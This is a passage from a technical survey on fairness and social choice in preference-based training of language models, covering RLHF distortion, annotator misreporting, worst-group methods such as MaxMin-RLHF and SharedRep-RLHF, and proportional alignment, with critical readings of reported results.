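In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison pool and the starting model. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly like η × B, where B bounds the difference between the two distributions on a logarithmic scale. If the compared responses come from the starting model, the distortion is proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant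 factor.

These results are compatible because the exponential example depends on a response that annotators see constantly and the starting model almost never writes. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. A developer who collects fresh comparisons of the starting model's answers should be close to the matched case, while one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may not be. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree. But a distortion proportional to η can still mean a large gap between RLHF and the utilitarian rule.

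### Why RLHF is a poor yardstick for the price of fairness

Researchers who train a model by a fair method often compare it with a model trained by ordinary RLHF. If the fair model does equally well on average, it is tempting to conclude that fairness cost nothing. But the price of fairness is a loss from the highest achievable total, and RLHF may fall short of that total itself. What the comparison measures is

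fair total / RLHF total = share kept by the fair rule / share kept by RLHF

If a fair rule and RLHF each keep 80% of the best total, the loss measured against RLHF is zero, but the true loss is 20%. In the compromise example with reliable users, the Nash rule chooses c, for a total of 8, and RLHF chooses a, for a total of 6. The Nash rule then appears to raise welfare by a third, although it only matches the utilitarian rule.

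Scoring both models with the pooled reward model favours RLHF, which maximises that reward. A fair method will therefore tend to score lower even if users are better off. To estimate how much total welfare a fair method loses, researchers need a separate measure of each user's utility.

### Multiplying the minority's utilities

Such a measure needs a scale, which can change the answer completely depending on how it is chosen. Suppose again that six users accept only a, which is worth 1 to each of them, and four accept only b. Each row of the table assumes a different worth of b to each of the four. The last column gives the loss from always giving a, as RLHF without the penalty does if users choose reliably.

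| Value of b to each of the four | Best total | Total under the Nash rule | Loss, Nash rule | Loss, always giving a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.4 | 26.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 5.2 | 13.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 15% | 25% |
| 5 | 20 | 11.6 | 42% | 70% |

The Nash policy is 60/40 in every row, since rescaling a user's utilities does not affect it, but the amount of welfare it loses varies. At 1.5, the four have as much at stake in total as the six, so every division of the probability gives the same total and no rule loses any welfare. At 2, the utilitarian rule switches to b. The Nash rule then loses 15% of the best total, but its total is 13% higher than always giving a would produce.

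If users always pick the response they like better, the comparison data are the same in every row and are consistent with any welfare loss from zero up to almost 60%. A developer can therefore choose the Nash policy without deciding whose preferences are stronger, but would have to decide that to say how much welfare the policy loses.

Normalising each person's utilities is one way to decide. Gölz and colleagues list the usual conventions in voting theory. Under unit range, each person's favourite response is worth 1 and their least favourite 0, so a favourite medical answer counts for no more than a favourite limerick. Under unit sum, each person's utilities add up to 1, which gives less weight to people who like several responses. If each of the six also liked two other responses equally, a would be worth 1/3 to each of them. Always giving a would then total 2 and always giving b would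 total 4, so the utilitarian rule would favour the minority. Under unit range, it would still favour a by 6 to 4.

Gölz and colleagues assume only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Some people can therefore care less than others about every response, but everyone's utility has the same upper limit.

Asking a language model to judge total welfare still requires a choice of weights. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models score travel plans for groups of two to eight people, including versions of each plan that were reworded or reordered without changing the content. When one of the models had to state how much weight each person deserved, its weights changed between versions of the same plan. With eight people, the changes in weights alone moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the typical spread between versions, and by 38% in the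 worst 5% of cases. Zheng and colleagues recommend fixing the weights before scoring any response, which makes them stable but does not show that they are right.

### Which rules reward misreporting

People may have a reason to lie when a developer asks how strongly they feel. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, and each rule in this report gives people different reasons to misreport. Suppose the ten users report how much their response is worth to them, and the true value is 1 for each.

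The utilitarian rule rewards overstatement. If one of the four claims that b is worth 3.1, the reported total for b becomes 6.1 and the model switches from always giving a to always giving b. The max-min rule, applied to the raw reports, rewards understatement. If one of the four claims that b is worth only 0.5, that person looks worst off, and the probability of b rises from 50% to 67%. Neither claim changes the result under the Nash rule, because each changes only the scale of that person's reported values.

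Under the Nash rule, people can gain by hiding a response they would accept. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* illustrates this with seven users. Two approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. If the user who approves b and c claims to approve only b, that user's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under the max-min rule and, by direct calculation, from 1/3 to 3/7 under the Nash rule. In both cases, the user still benefits from c, which the rule now includes only because the last user approves it.

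The paper measures the danger by a rule's incentive ratio, which is the largest factor by which anyone can multiply their utility by lying.

| Rule | Incentive ratio with approval ballots |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 |
| Nash | 2 |
| Max-min | grows in proportion to the number of responses |
| Maximum payment | grows in proportion to the number of users |

A ratio of 1 means that lying never helps. The Nash rule's ratio of 2 means that someone with a utility of 0.3 can raise it to at most 0.6 by lying. This ratio also holds for graded preferences if utilities are concave, and no rule that satisfies average fair share can have a lower one. In the paper's experiments, almost every population included someone who could gain by lying under the Nash rule, but the gains were always small. Gains from lying were much larger under the max-min and maximum payment rules.

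Brandl and colleagues had earlier proved that a strategyproof rule, under which no user can gain by misreporting, must sometimes either leave a user with nothing or miss a change that would help someone and hurt nobody. For proportional training, Kim and colleagues use a weaker safeguard that ties what a group can gain by misreporting to the group's size.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that ordinary RLHF is also open to misreporting, because annotators can exploit the Borda rule. In the earlier Borda example, RLHF chose b although six of the ten users preferred a. If three of those six falsely report that they prefer c to b, b's average win rate falls from 70% to 55%, and a wins with 60%.

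Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods designed for diverse preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF (which trains for the worst-off group), have the same weakness. For a method that maximises total welfare, they construct a case where a single dishonest annotator reduces the total from near its maximum to almost zero. The annotator claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody, which distorts the policy in that annotator's favour.

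They also prove that any strategyproof method can keep as little as 1/k of the best total welfare with k annotators, or 1% with 100. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that any rule nobody can game either follows one person's ranking or chooses between two preset options. Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, which is strategyproof and respects unanimous preferences. It always keeps at least 1/k of the best total, so no strategyproof method has a better worst case. The utilitarian rule with approval ballots avoids this limit only because it assumes that preferences don't differ in strength.

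Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each annotator's weight on every feature and takes the median for each feature. If five annotators' weights on a feature are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last annotator claims 10 instead, the average rises from 0.4 to 2.28 but the median stays at 0.4. The method also uses cautious estimates to allow for limited data. If the model can adjust each feature independently and the data cover enough cases, annotators can gain only a little by lying, and the policy's total welfare approaches the best possible as the numbers of annotators and comparisons increase.

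That convergence depends on the median annotator being close to the average one. If six annotators put a weight of 1 on directness and four put a weight of −2 on it, the average is −0.2 and total welfare is higher with less directness. The median is 1, so the method trains the model to be more direct. Using the median prevents the four annotators from changing the result by exaggerating, but it also leaves out the strength of their preference if they really do care twice as much.

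## Training for the worst-off group

A developer following the max-min rule has to know how well a policy serves each group, but preference data seldom record which annotators belong to the same group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring the groups from the comparisons and then training for the worst-off group. Later papers on worst-group training often treat this method as the baseline to improve on.

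### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The developer first chooses how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model gives their choices the highest probability. Suppose one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90%, and another gives them 40%, 50% and 30%. The products are 0.504 and 0.06, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The developer then refits each reward model to its group's comparisons and sorts the annotators again, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. This is a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method for finding hidden groups.

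The developer then trains the policy in rounds. Each round, the developer estimates the current policy's average reward for every group and updates the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, regardless of that group's size, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the six-against-four example, a policy with an 80% probability of giving response a leaves the four users worst off, so the update shifts probability to b. Once b passes 50%, the six become worst off and the next update shifts some probability back to a.

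The method averages each group's reward over many responses before finding the lowest average. The formulas that *APPA* builds on can instead take the minimum separately for each response. That can favour a bland response worth 0.05 to both groups over an even mix of their favourites, as in the earlier example where the model could not randomise. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) avoids this problem by applying its rules to the groups' expected rewards. These rules range from a weighted sum to the worst case, and the paper reduces each one to a series of ordinary weighted sums, which are easier to train on.

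Applying the max-min rule to a few groups instead of many individuals limits how much total welfare it can lose. With two groups that have the same maximum average utility, the rule loses at most half of the best total. But a group's average can hide members whom the policy serves badly, and looking for ten groups instead of two may change who counts as worst off.

### The baseline behind the reported gains

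Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. In their simulated population, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This experiment shows that a single reward can miss a compromise that suits both groups, but it provides little evidence about the loss when no such compromise exists.

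For a larger test, the researchers used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups, A and B. The clustering step sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds. The researchers also trained single reward models on mixtures of the two groups, from equal numbers to ten A users for each B user. Going from equal numbers to ten to one lowered the accuracy of predicting B's choices from 70.4% to 42% and raised it for A's from 66.8% to 71.6%.

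They repeated the policy training on three datasets, each with its own pair of preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original Tulu2-7B's.

| Dataset | Group | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 1 | B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 1 | Mean of A and B | 58.8% | 54.0% | 50.1% |
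| 2 | A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| 2 | B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | Mean of A and B | 55.3% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| 3 | B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |
| 3 | Mean of A and B | 56.7% | 54.2% | 50.5% |

MaxMin-RLHF is usually said to raise the average win rate by more than 16% and the minority's by more than 33%, without making the majority worse off. These are relative gains, and they match the results on the first dataset when the baseline is the ten-to-one model. There, B's win rate rises from 45.1% to 60%, or 33%, and the mean rises by 17%. On the other two datasets, the mean rises by 11% and 12%.

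These figures overstate the rise in total welfare because the mean counts both groups equally, although A has ten times as many users. Weighted by group size, the average in the first dataset rises from 54.2% to 57.7%, a gain of 6.5%. The max-min model also seems to have had better data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users they clustered as evenly divided, so the method could learn from many B users, while the ten-to-one baseline was trained on few. Compared with the single reward model trained on equal groups, the max-min model raises the mean by 9%, 3% and 4%.

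The claim that the majority lost nothing roughly holds against these baselines. When the two-to-one and six-to-one mixtures are included, A did better under max-min training in nine of twelve comparisons and worse by at most 1.1 percentage points in the other three. B did better in all twelve. But with 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the differences for A could easily be due to chance.

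These baselines are all single-reward models, and RLHF with a single reward can fall well short of the best total. Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a utilitarian baseline, which would use the same two group rewards as MaxMin-RLHF and maximise their average, weighted by group size. Where max-min training raised both groups' win rates above a baseline's, that baseline was not maximising any weighted average of those win rates, so pooling the rewards missed an improvement for both groups. The majority might still do worse under max-min than under the utilitarian rule, and these data don't measure the price of fairness.

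### When the worst-off group has few annotations

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward only from that group's comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows that this is a problem for small groups, because the bound on the error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100, so its bound is about ten times as large as one based on all 10,000. The max-min rule makes such errors more damaging, because whenever the minority has the lowest estimated reward, the policy trains on that estimate alone.

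Mukherjee and colleagues' method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a small set of features from everybody's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on those features. If both groups like short answers to some degree, the majority's comparisons help the reward model recognise a short answer, and the minority's comparisons are needed only to estimate how much the minority values one. Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for every group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This bound cannot hold for arbitrarily small groups, because the weights for a group with no comparisons would be undetermined.

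The method was tested on film reviews, with a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority whose score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. The "gold policy", a max-min policy trained on the true scores for comparison, scored 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority. The table's averages weight each group by its share of users.

| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF, minority | MaxMin-RLHF, majority | MaxMin-RLHF, average | SharedRep-RLHF, minority | SharedRep-RLHF, majority | SharedRep-RLHF, average |
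|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.445 | 0.446 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.567 | 0.570 | 0.690 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.592 | 0.598 | 0.706 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.745 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better for both groups at every share. MaxMin-RLHF is meant to help the worst-off group, but under it the majority had the lower score in every row. Poor reward estimates can cause this by making the wrong group look worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how much data is enough to identify the worst-off group. When the groups differ substantially, this amount grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between them, so halving the gap takes sixteen times as much data.

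The second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both groups' scores gave 20% weight to correctness, with the other 80% going to brevity for the majority and step-by-step Socratic explanation for the minority. With a 5% minority, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the gold policy's on the minority's score for 4.9% of prompts, compared with 25.3% for SharedRep-RLHF. The paper's reported gain of "up to 20%" is this difference in percentage points. A policy that matched the gold policy would score higher on about 50% of prompts.

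In this test, the minority sometimes scored lower under SharedRep-RLHF than under MaxMin-RLHF. At a 20% share, the minority scored 0.270 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.296 under MaxMin-RLHF, though the majority scored higher under SharedRep-RLHF, at 0.599 compared with 0.522. At 15%, both groups did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF. The minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF also varied irregularly with its share. It was 0.239 at 1%, 0.137 at 5%, 0.194 at 10% and 0.317 at 15%, so random differences between training runs may explain some of these results.

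In a third test, on general dialogue, the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. This time the majority was worst off, even though it had most of the annotations. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's gain, but the result is worse under the max-min rule because the worst-off group's score fell.

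### Separating the rule's loss from the estimation loss

A model trained by the max-min rule can lose total welfare in two ways:

total lost = (best total − total under the exact max-min policy) + (total under the exact max-min policy − total under the trained policy)

Only the first part is the price of fairness. The second part comes from badly estimated rewards and imperfect training, and a developer can reduce it by collecting more annotations from the minority.

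The gold policy makes it possible to estimate the second part. On film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF's average was 29% to 47% below the gold policy's, and SharedRep-RLHF's was 10% to 21% below.

The published results give only an upper limit for the first part, the loss from the rule itself, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not report a utilitarian policy trained on the true scores. If scores cannot exceed 1, as their normalisation suggests, neither can the best possible average. The gold policy averages between 0.840 and 0.848 on film reviews, depending on the minority's share, so it loses at most about 16% of the best total. The true loss could be much smaller. The same calculation gives a limit of 22% to 29% on the mathematics problems. On film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF therefore lost more from poor estimation and training than it could have lost from the rule itself.

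Even with plentiful data, deciding which group is worst off requires an assumption about reward levels, because comparisons show only differences in reward. Suppose two groups each assign a reward of 1 to their own preferred response and 0 to the other group's. The max-min rule then gives each response half the time. Adding 0.5 to the second group's reward for every response would not change any of its choices, but the rule would then give the first group's response 75% of the time. The conference version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) rules out such shifts by assuming a linear reward model. This assumption makes the levels comparable but does not show that they match people's welfare.

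### Worst-group training without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt DPO to protect the worst-off group. They calculate a separate loss for each group, which is high when the policy predicts that group's choices badly, and minimise the largest of these losses. During training, a group's weight grows as its losses accumulate, so the updates concentrate on badly served groups without dropping the others. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.)

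Since this objective can hurt average performance, Ramesh and colleagues also propose a version with a setting χ between 0 and 1, which minimises

(1 − χ) × average group loss + χ × largest group loss

At χ = 0 the objective is the ordinary average loss, and at χ = 1 only the worst group's loss counts. Suppose one policy gives two groups losses of 0.4 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.65 and 0.7. The first has the lower average, 0.6 against 0.675, and the second has the lower maximum. The second policy has the lower objective value once χ exceeds about 0.43. The developer also chooses how much each group counts in the average, and weighting groups by their number of users comes closest to total welfare. Ramesh and colleagues leave tuning χ for particular applications to future work.

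Ramesh and colleagues also depart from MaxMin-RLHF by putting the group's name in the prompt, which lets the model give different groups different answers. They prove that the ideal policy is then the same whether the developer maximises the average or the minimum, because each group gets its own best policy. A tradeoff appears in practice because one model has to learn all of these policies at once from limited data.

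In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to choose the most popular survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Worst-group training lowered the largest loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. They plotted results for individual countries and for the worst one, but gave no average across countries. If they numbered the countries in the order they list them, Egypt and Japan had the lowest accuracy at the start, and Japan had the most data. A model can therefore serve a group badly for reasons other than scarce annotations. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this case to the original model's difficulty with those groups' answers.

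They simulated the two causes separately. When two groups differed only in size, giving more weight to each comparison from the smaller group did almost as well as worst-group training. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, that reweighting had no effect and worst-group training helped. In some simulations, a variant of the method lowered the largest loss but increased the worst group's shortfall in true reward. A lower training loss for a group is therefore weak evidence that the group is better off.

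### Experiments from 2026 with averages and minima

The max-min rule compares groups' reward levels, so training may focus mostly on a group that no policy can please. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare each group's welfare with the most that any single policy could give that group. Their method lets answers vary by group, and the groups may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same policy. These correspond to losses of about 7% and 22% of the most that a single policy could give that group.

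Distortion fell in every group evaluated, so the worst-off group gained without any of the others losing. But these percentages describe one group's loss instead of the loss in total welfare, so they are not prices of fairness. Small groups also remain harder to serve. If a group has 1% of users, the whole dataset needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to give it the same guarantee as a group that includes everyone.

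*APPA* comes closer to the comparison that MaxMin-RLHF lacked, because it tests one policy trained on the average of the groups' rewards and another trained on the lowest. It reports the mean and minimum scores across groups for three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. Training on the lowest reward reduced overall alignment, and training on the average served the worst-off groups poorly. A third method, which adjusts each group's weight during training, raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over training on the average.

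The difference between the first two policies' mean scores still would not be the price of fairness, because training on the average often did not reach the highest possible average. *APPA* reports that adaptive weighting improved the mean as well as the minimum in most of the setups. A higher mean score also doesn't necessarily mean higher total welfare, because the scores measure how closely the model's answers match each group's predicted survey responses, and the mean weights every country or demographic group equally, whatever its population.

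## Training for proportional and Nash outcomes

To train for proportional representation, a developer needs to know what share of users rank each response first. When a prompt has two possible responses, comparisons reveal this share, because a response that 60% of users prefer wins 60% of the votes. With three or more, populations with different first choices can produce the same comparison data.

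### First choices that comparisons cannot identify

Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations. In the first, a third of users rank three responses in the order a, b, c; a third rank them b, a, c; and a third rank them c, a, b. In the second, two-thirds rank them a, b, c and one-third rank them c, b, a. In both, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each with two-thirds of the votes. Random dictatorship would give each response a probability of one-third in the first population. In the second, it would give probabilities of two-thirds to a, one-third to c and zero to b. A developer who sees only the pooled win rates cannot tell which of these policies is right.

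Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper bound on each response's share of first choices. People who rank a response first vote for it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate against any single rival. Call this lowest win rate u. With m responses, the method sets

probability of response i = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + uₘ)

In the example, the bounds are 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, so the policy assigns 50% probability to a and 25% each to b and c. These probabilities match neither population exactly, but in both, every group's favourite response gets at least 75% of the group's share. The guaranteed fraction is always 1/(u₁ + … + uₘ), which a developer can calculate from the comparisons.

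The method satisfies two new axioms, neither of which holds for Nash learning or for RLHF without the penalty:

- Population-proportional alignment: every group's favourite response has a probability of at least α times the group's share, where α is above zero and may depend on the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting, a group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that includes everyone could reach a probability of 1.

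For this method, γ₁ and γ₂ are both 1/2, so a group with 40% of users can never get more than 70%. The actual gain is often much smaller. In another example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of users rank a, b, c, 45% rank b, a, c, and 25% rank c, a, b. RLHF without the penalty chooses a. If the 45% falsely report that they prefer c to a, it always chooses b. By direct calculation, the same lie under the proportional method raises b's probability from 36% to 45%, which equals the group's share of users.

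The guarantee of proportionality can be weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/m of its share, where m is the number of responses. With ten responses, that is 20%. The difficult case is a population where every comparison ends in a tie, although half the users rank one response first and the other half rank it last. The bounds for any two responses add up to at most 1, so Kim and colleagues' method always guarantees every group at least 2/m of its share, which is the best guarantee possible from pooled comparisons.

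### Moving towards the Condorcet winner

Some developers may want to give the majority more influence than its share. The Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a majority vote. No rule can always choose the Condorcet winner with certainty and also satisfy population-proportional alignment. In the six-against-four example, choosing it with certainty would leave the four with no influence.

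Kim and colleagues add a parameter, λ, that moves the policy between these two aims. (They call it β, which already has another meaning in RLHF.) Each response's probability becomes proportional to uᵢ × e^(λuᵢ). At λ = 0 this is the original method. As λ grows, the policy approaches the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the six-against-four example, the probability of a is 60% at λ = 0, 80% at λ = 5 and 92% at λ = 10. The loss of total welfare falls from 13.3% to 6.6% and then 2.8%.

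That improvement depends on having no compromise response. If we add a response c worth 0.8 to everyone, six users rank a, c, b and four rank b, c, a. Population-proportional alignment counts only first choices, so it gives no credit for c, and random dictatorship loses 35% of the best total. If users choose reliably, the bounds are 0.6 for a and 0.4 each for b and c. The method then assigns 43% probability to a and 29% each to b and c, and loses 25% of the best total.

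It does better than random dictatorship here only because pooled win rates make c look like a possible favourite. If c were worth 0.1 to everyone, the users' rankings and the policy would stay the same, but its loss would be 33%, compared with 13.3% for random dictatorship.

Raising λ does not change total welfare in the version where c is worth 0.8. Total welfare is 6 if the policy always gives a, 4 if it always gives b, and 8 if it always gives c. The policy gives b and c equal probability at every value of λ, so the total is always 6. Raising λ does increase the policy's win rate against a randomly chosen response, from 51% to 57%, so a higher win rate does not prove that total welfare is higher.

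### How win rates change with proportionality

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 simulated comparisons for each of 50 trials. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability by its share of first choices and took the lowest ratio, so a score of 1 would be perfectly proportional.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio of probability to share |
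|---|---|---|
| Proportional, λ = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |

As λ increased, the proportional method's win rate rose to 77.8% and its ratio fell to 0. The most proportional policy therefore had a win rate 23% lower than RLHF's. This gap doesn't measure lost total welfare, because a win counts the same whether the viewer strongly prefers the film or barely does. Win rate also favours RLHF, because RLHF chooses the film with the highest Borda score, which maximises the win rate against a random film.

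Converting these win rates to welfare requires an assumption about utilities. If each person's utility fell in equal steps from 1 for their favourite film to 0 for their least favourite, average utility would be about 0.79 under RLHF and 0.60 under the proportional method, a loss of 24%. The loss could be very different if people loved three films and were indifferent to the other 17.

The proportional method was much harder to manipulate than RLHF or Nash learning. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method at λ = 1.

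For language models, the developer first trains a selector to find the rival that most often beats each response, which gives an estimate of the bounds. The developer then trains the policy to match the probabilities calculated from those bounds. Kim and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, and compared it with DPO. In one test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, GPT-4.1 simulated an 80% majority and a 20% minority who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The win rates are against the original model.

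| Test | Measure | Proportional, λ = 0 | Proportional, λ = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 61.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Colours | Lowest ratio | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Expertise | Lowest ratio | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Style | Lowest ratio | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

In the colour test, the method lowered the win rate by 24 percentage points, and the worst-represented group still had only 9% of its proper influence. The win rate fell little in the expertise test, but the ratio barely changed either, so that test doesn't show that proportionality can be achieved with little loss. With two groups, the exact method would reach a ratio of 1, so the policies in both GPT-4.1 tests fell far short of the one the theory describes. Kim and colleagues attribute the less distinct tradeoff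 in these tests largely to noise, because GPT-4.1 also had to judge which group each answer suited.

### Learning each party's reward first

A developer who records which group made each comparison can estimate each group's preferences separately. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses training with labelled parties, where a party can be one person or a group. In its opening example, half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. The pooled comparisons are all tied, so a single reward model cannot identify B as the compromise. With separate rewards, the Nash and max-min rules both select B.

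The method first estimates all the parties' rewards together from a few shared features, as the later SharedRep-RLHF method does, and then calculates a margin of error around each party's reward. For each candidate policy, it finds the lowest welfare consistent with those margins, and it selects the policy with the highest such value. This keeps it from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

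The developer can apply the utilitarian, Nash or max-min rule to the parties' expected rewards. For the Nash version, Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C × √((r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ))/n)

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, M the number of parties, d the number of original features and r the number of shared ones. C is larger when the comparisons provide less information about the responses the best policy would give. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each party halves the bound. Adding parties reduces the middle term, because more parties contribute to learning the shared features.

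This guarantee compares the trained policy's Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards, with the highest Nash welfare any permitted policy could achieve. It therefore limits the loss from poor estimation, but not the total welfare lost by pursuing fairness.

The permitted policies are deterministic, so they always give the same response to a given prompt. Because the method averages rewards over prompts, such a policy can still please different parties on different prompts. In the opening example, B is the only fair choice because randomising is not allowed. A random policy that gave A and C half the time each would also be worth 1/2 to both parties.

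Zhong and colleagues also give every party equal weight regardless of its size. If the six users and the four users form two parties, the best policy under the Nash version would be an even split across similar prompts instead of 60/40. Total welfare across all ten users would then be 16.7% below the maximum, the same loss as under the max-min rule. The utilitarian version would score a and b equally, although always giving a produces the higher total. To match the rules as applied to individual users, a developer would have to weight parties by size or treat each person as a party.

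The Nash version requires positive rewards, so the method adds a fixed constant to each one. As Zhong and colleagues note, changing this constant can change which policy is best, so a developer who reports using the Nash rule also needs to report the constant.

When preferences are cyclic and no reward can represent them, Zhong and colleagues instead train towards a maximal lottery. Like Nash learning, this does not guarantee that a minority's influence will be proportional to its size.

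### Several reward models instead of one

Developers often lack party labels but have several annotators' votes on the same pair of responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses these votes to train a set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example of six users who prefer *a* and four who prefer *b*, two models are enough, one with weight 0.6 that scores *a* higher and one with weight 0.4 that scores *b* higher.

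Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally hard even for a single prompt. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of models proportional to 1/ε is always enough to keep the average squared error within ε, regardless of the number of annotators. Their practical method trains one reward model on the vote shares, then repeatedly trains another on the remaining error and adjusts the weights.

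They tested it on four datasets, in which the majority's average share of the votes ranged from 63% to 84%. Two to four models were enough to predict vote shares better than any single model that always picks a winner. Such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a pair that splits 60/40. That baseline is easy to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split if the developer uses its probabilities instead of its preferred response. The tests measured calibration, which does not determine total welfare.

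Halpern and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one policy for each reward model. The developer can then sample a policy in proportion to its weight (distributional pluralism), pick the one that suits the user (steerable pluralism), or combine the answers from all of them (Overton pluralism). Total welfare depends on which option the developer chooses.

Pairwise calibration also doesn't determine first choices. In the earlier example with identical win rates, a set of three equally weighted models and a set of two models weighted 2/3 and 1/3 both fit the comparisons perfectly. Sampling from the three-model set gives b a third of the time, but sampling from the two-model set never does. Halpern and colleagues recommend collecting rankings, or asking people to pick the best of several responses, to capture such differences.

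They also show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This could exclude extreme views, but it could also leave an ordinary minority with no representation while the average error stays low. Suppose nine users prefer a and one prefers b. The model for b disagrees with 90% of users and the model for a with 10%. If the developer removes any model that disagrees more than five times as often as the best one, the model for b is removed, and the squared calibration error rises only from 0 to 0.01.

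Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study a related problem, in which a developer has n people's full rankings and wants to represent them with only k rankings. Each of the k rankings then stands for n/k people. The paper defines three requirements, which apply for every whole number t up to k:

- Positional proportionality: if at least t × n/k people place a response in their top few positions, at least t output rankings must also place it that high.
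- Pairwise proportionality: if at least t × n/k people prefer one response to another, at least t output rankings must agree.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if at least t × n/k people rank the same set of responses above all others, at least t output rankings must do so too. The order within the set can differ.

In the six-against-four example with compromise response c, five output rankings would each represent two users. Positional proportionality then requires a to come first in three rankings and b in two, with c second in all five. This retains the fact that c is everyone's second choice, which random dictatorship does not use. With only two output rankings, each would represent five users, and both could be a, c, b, because the four users who prefer b are too few to be guaranteed representation.

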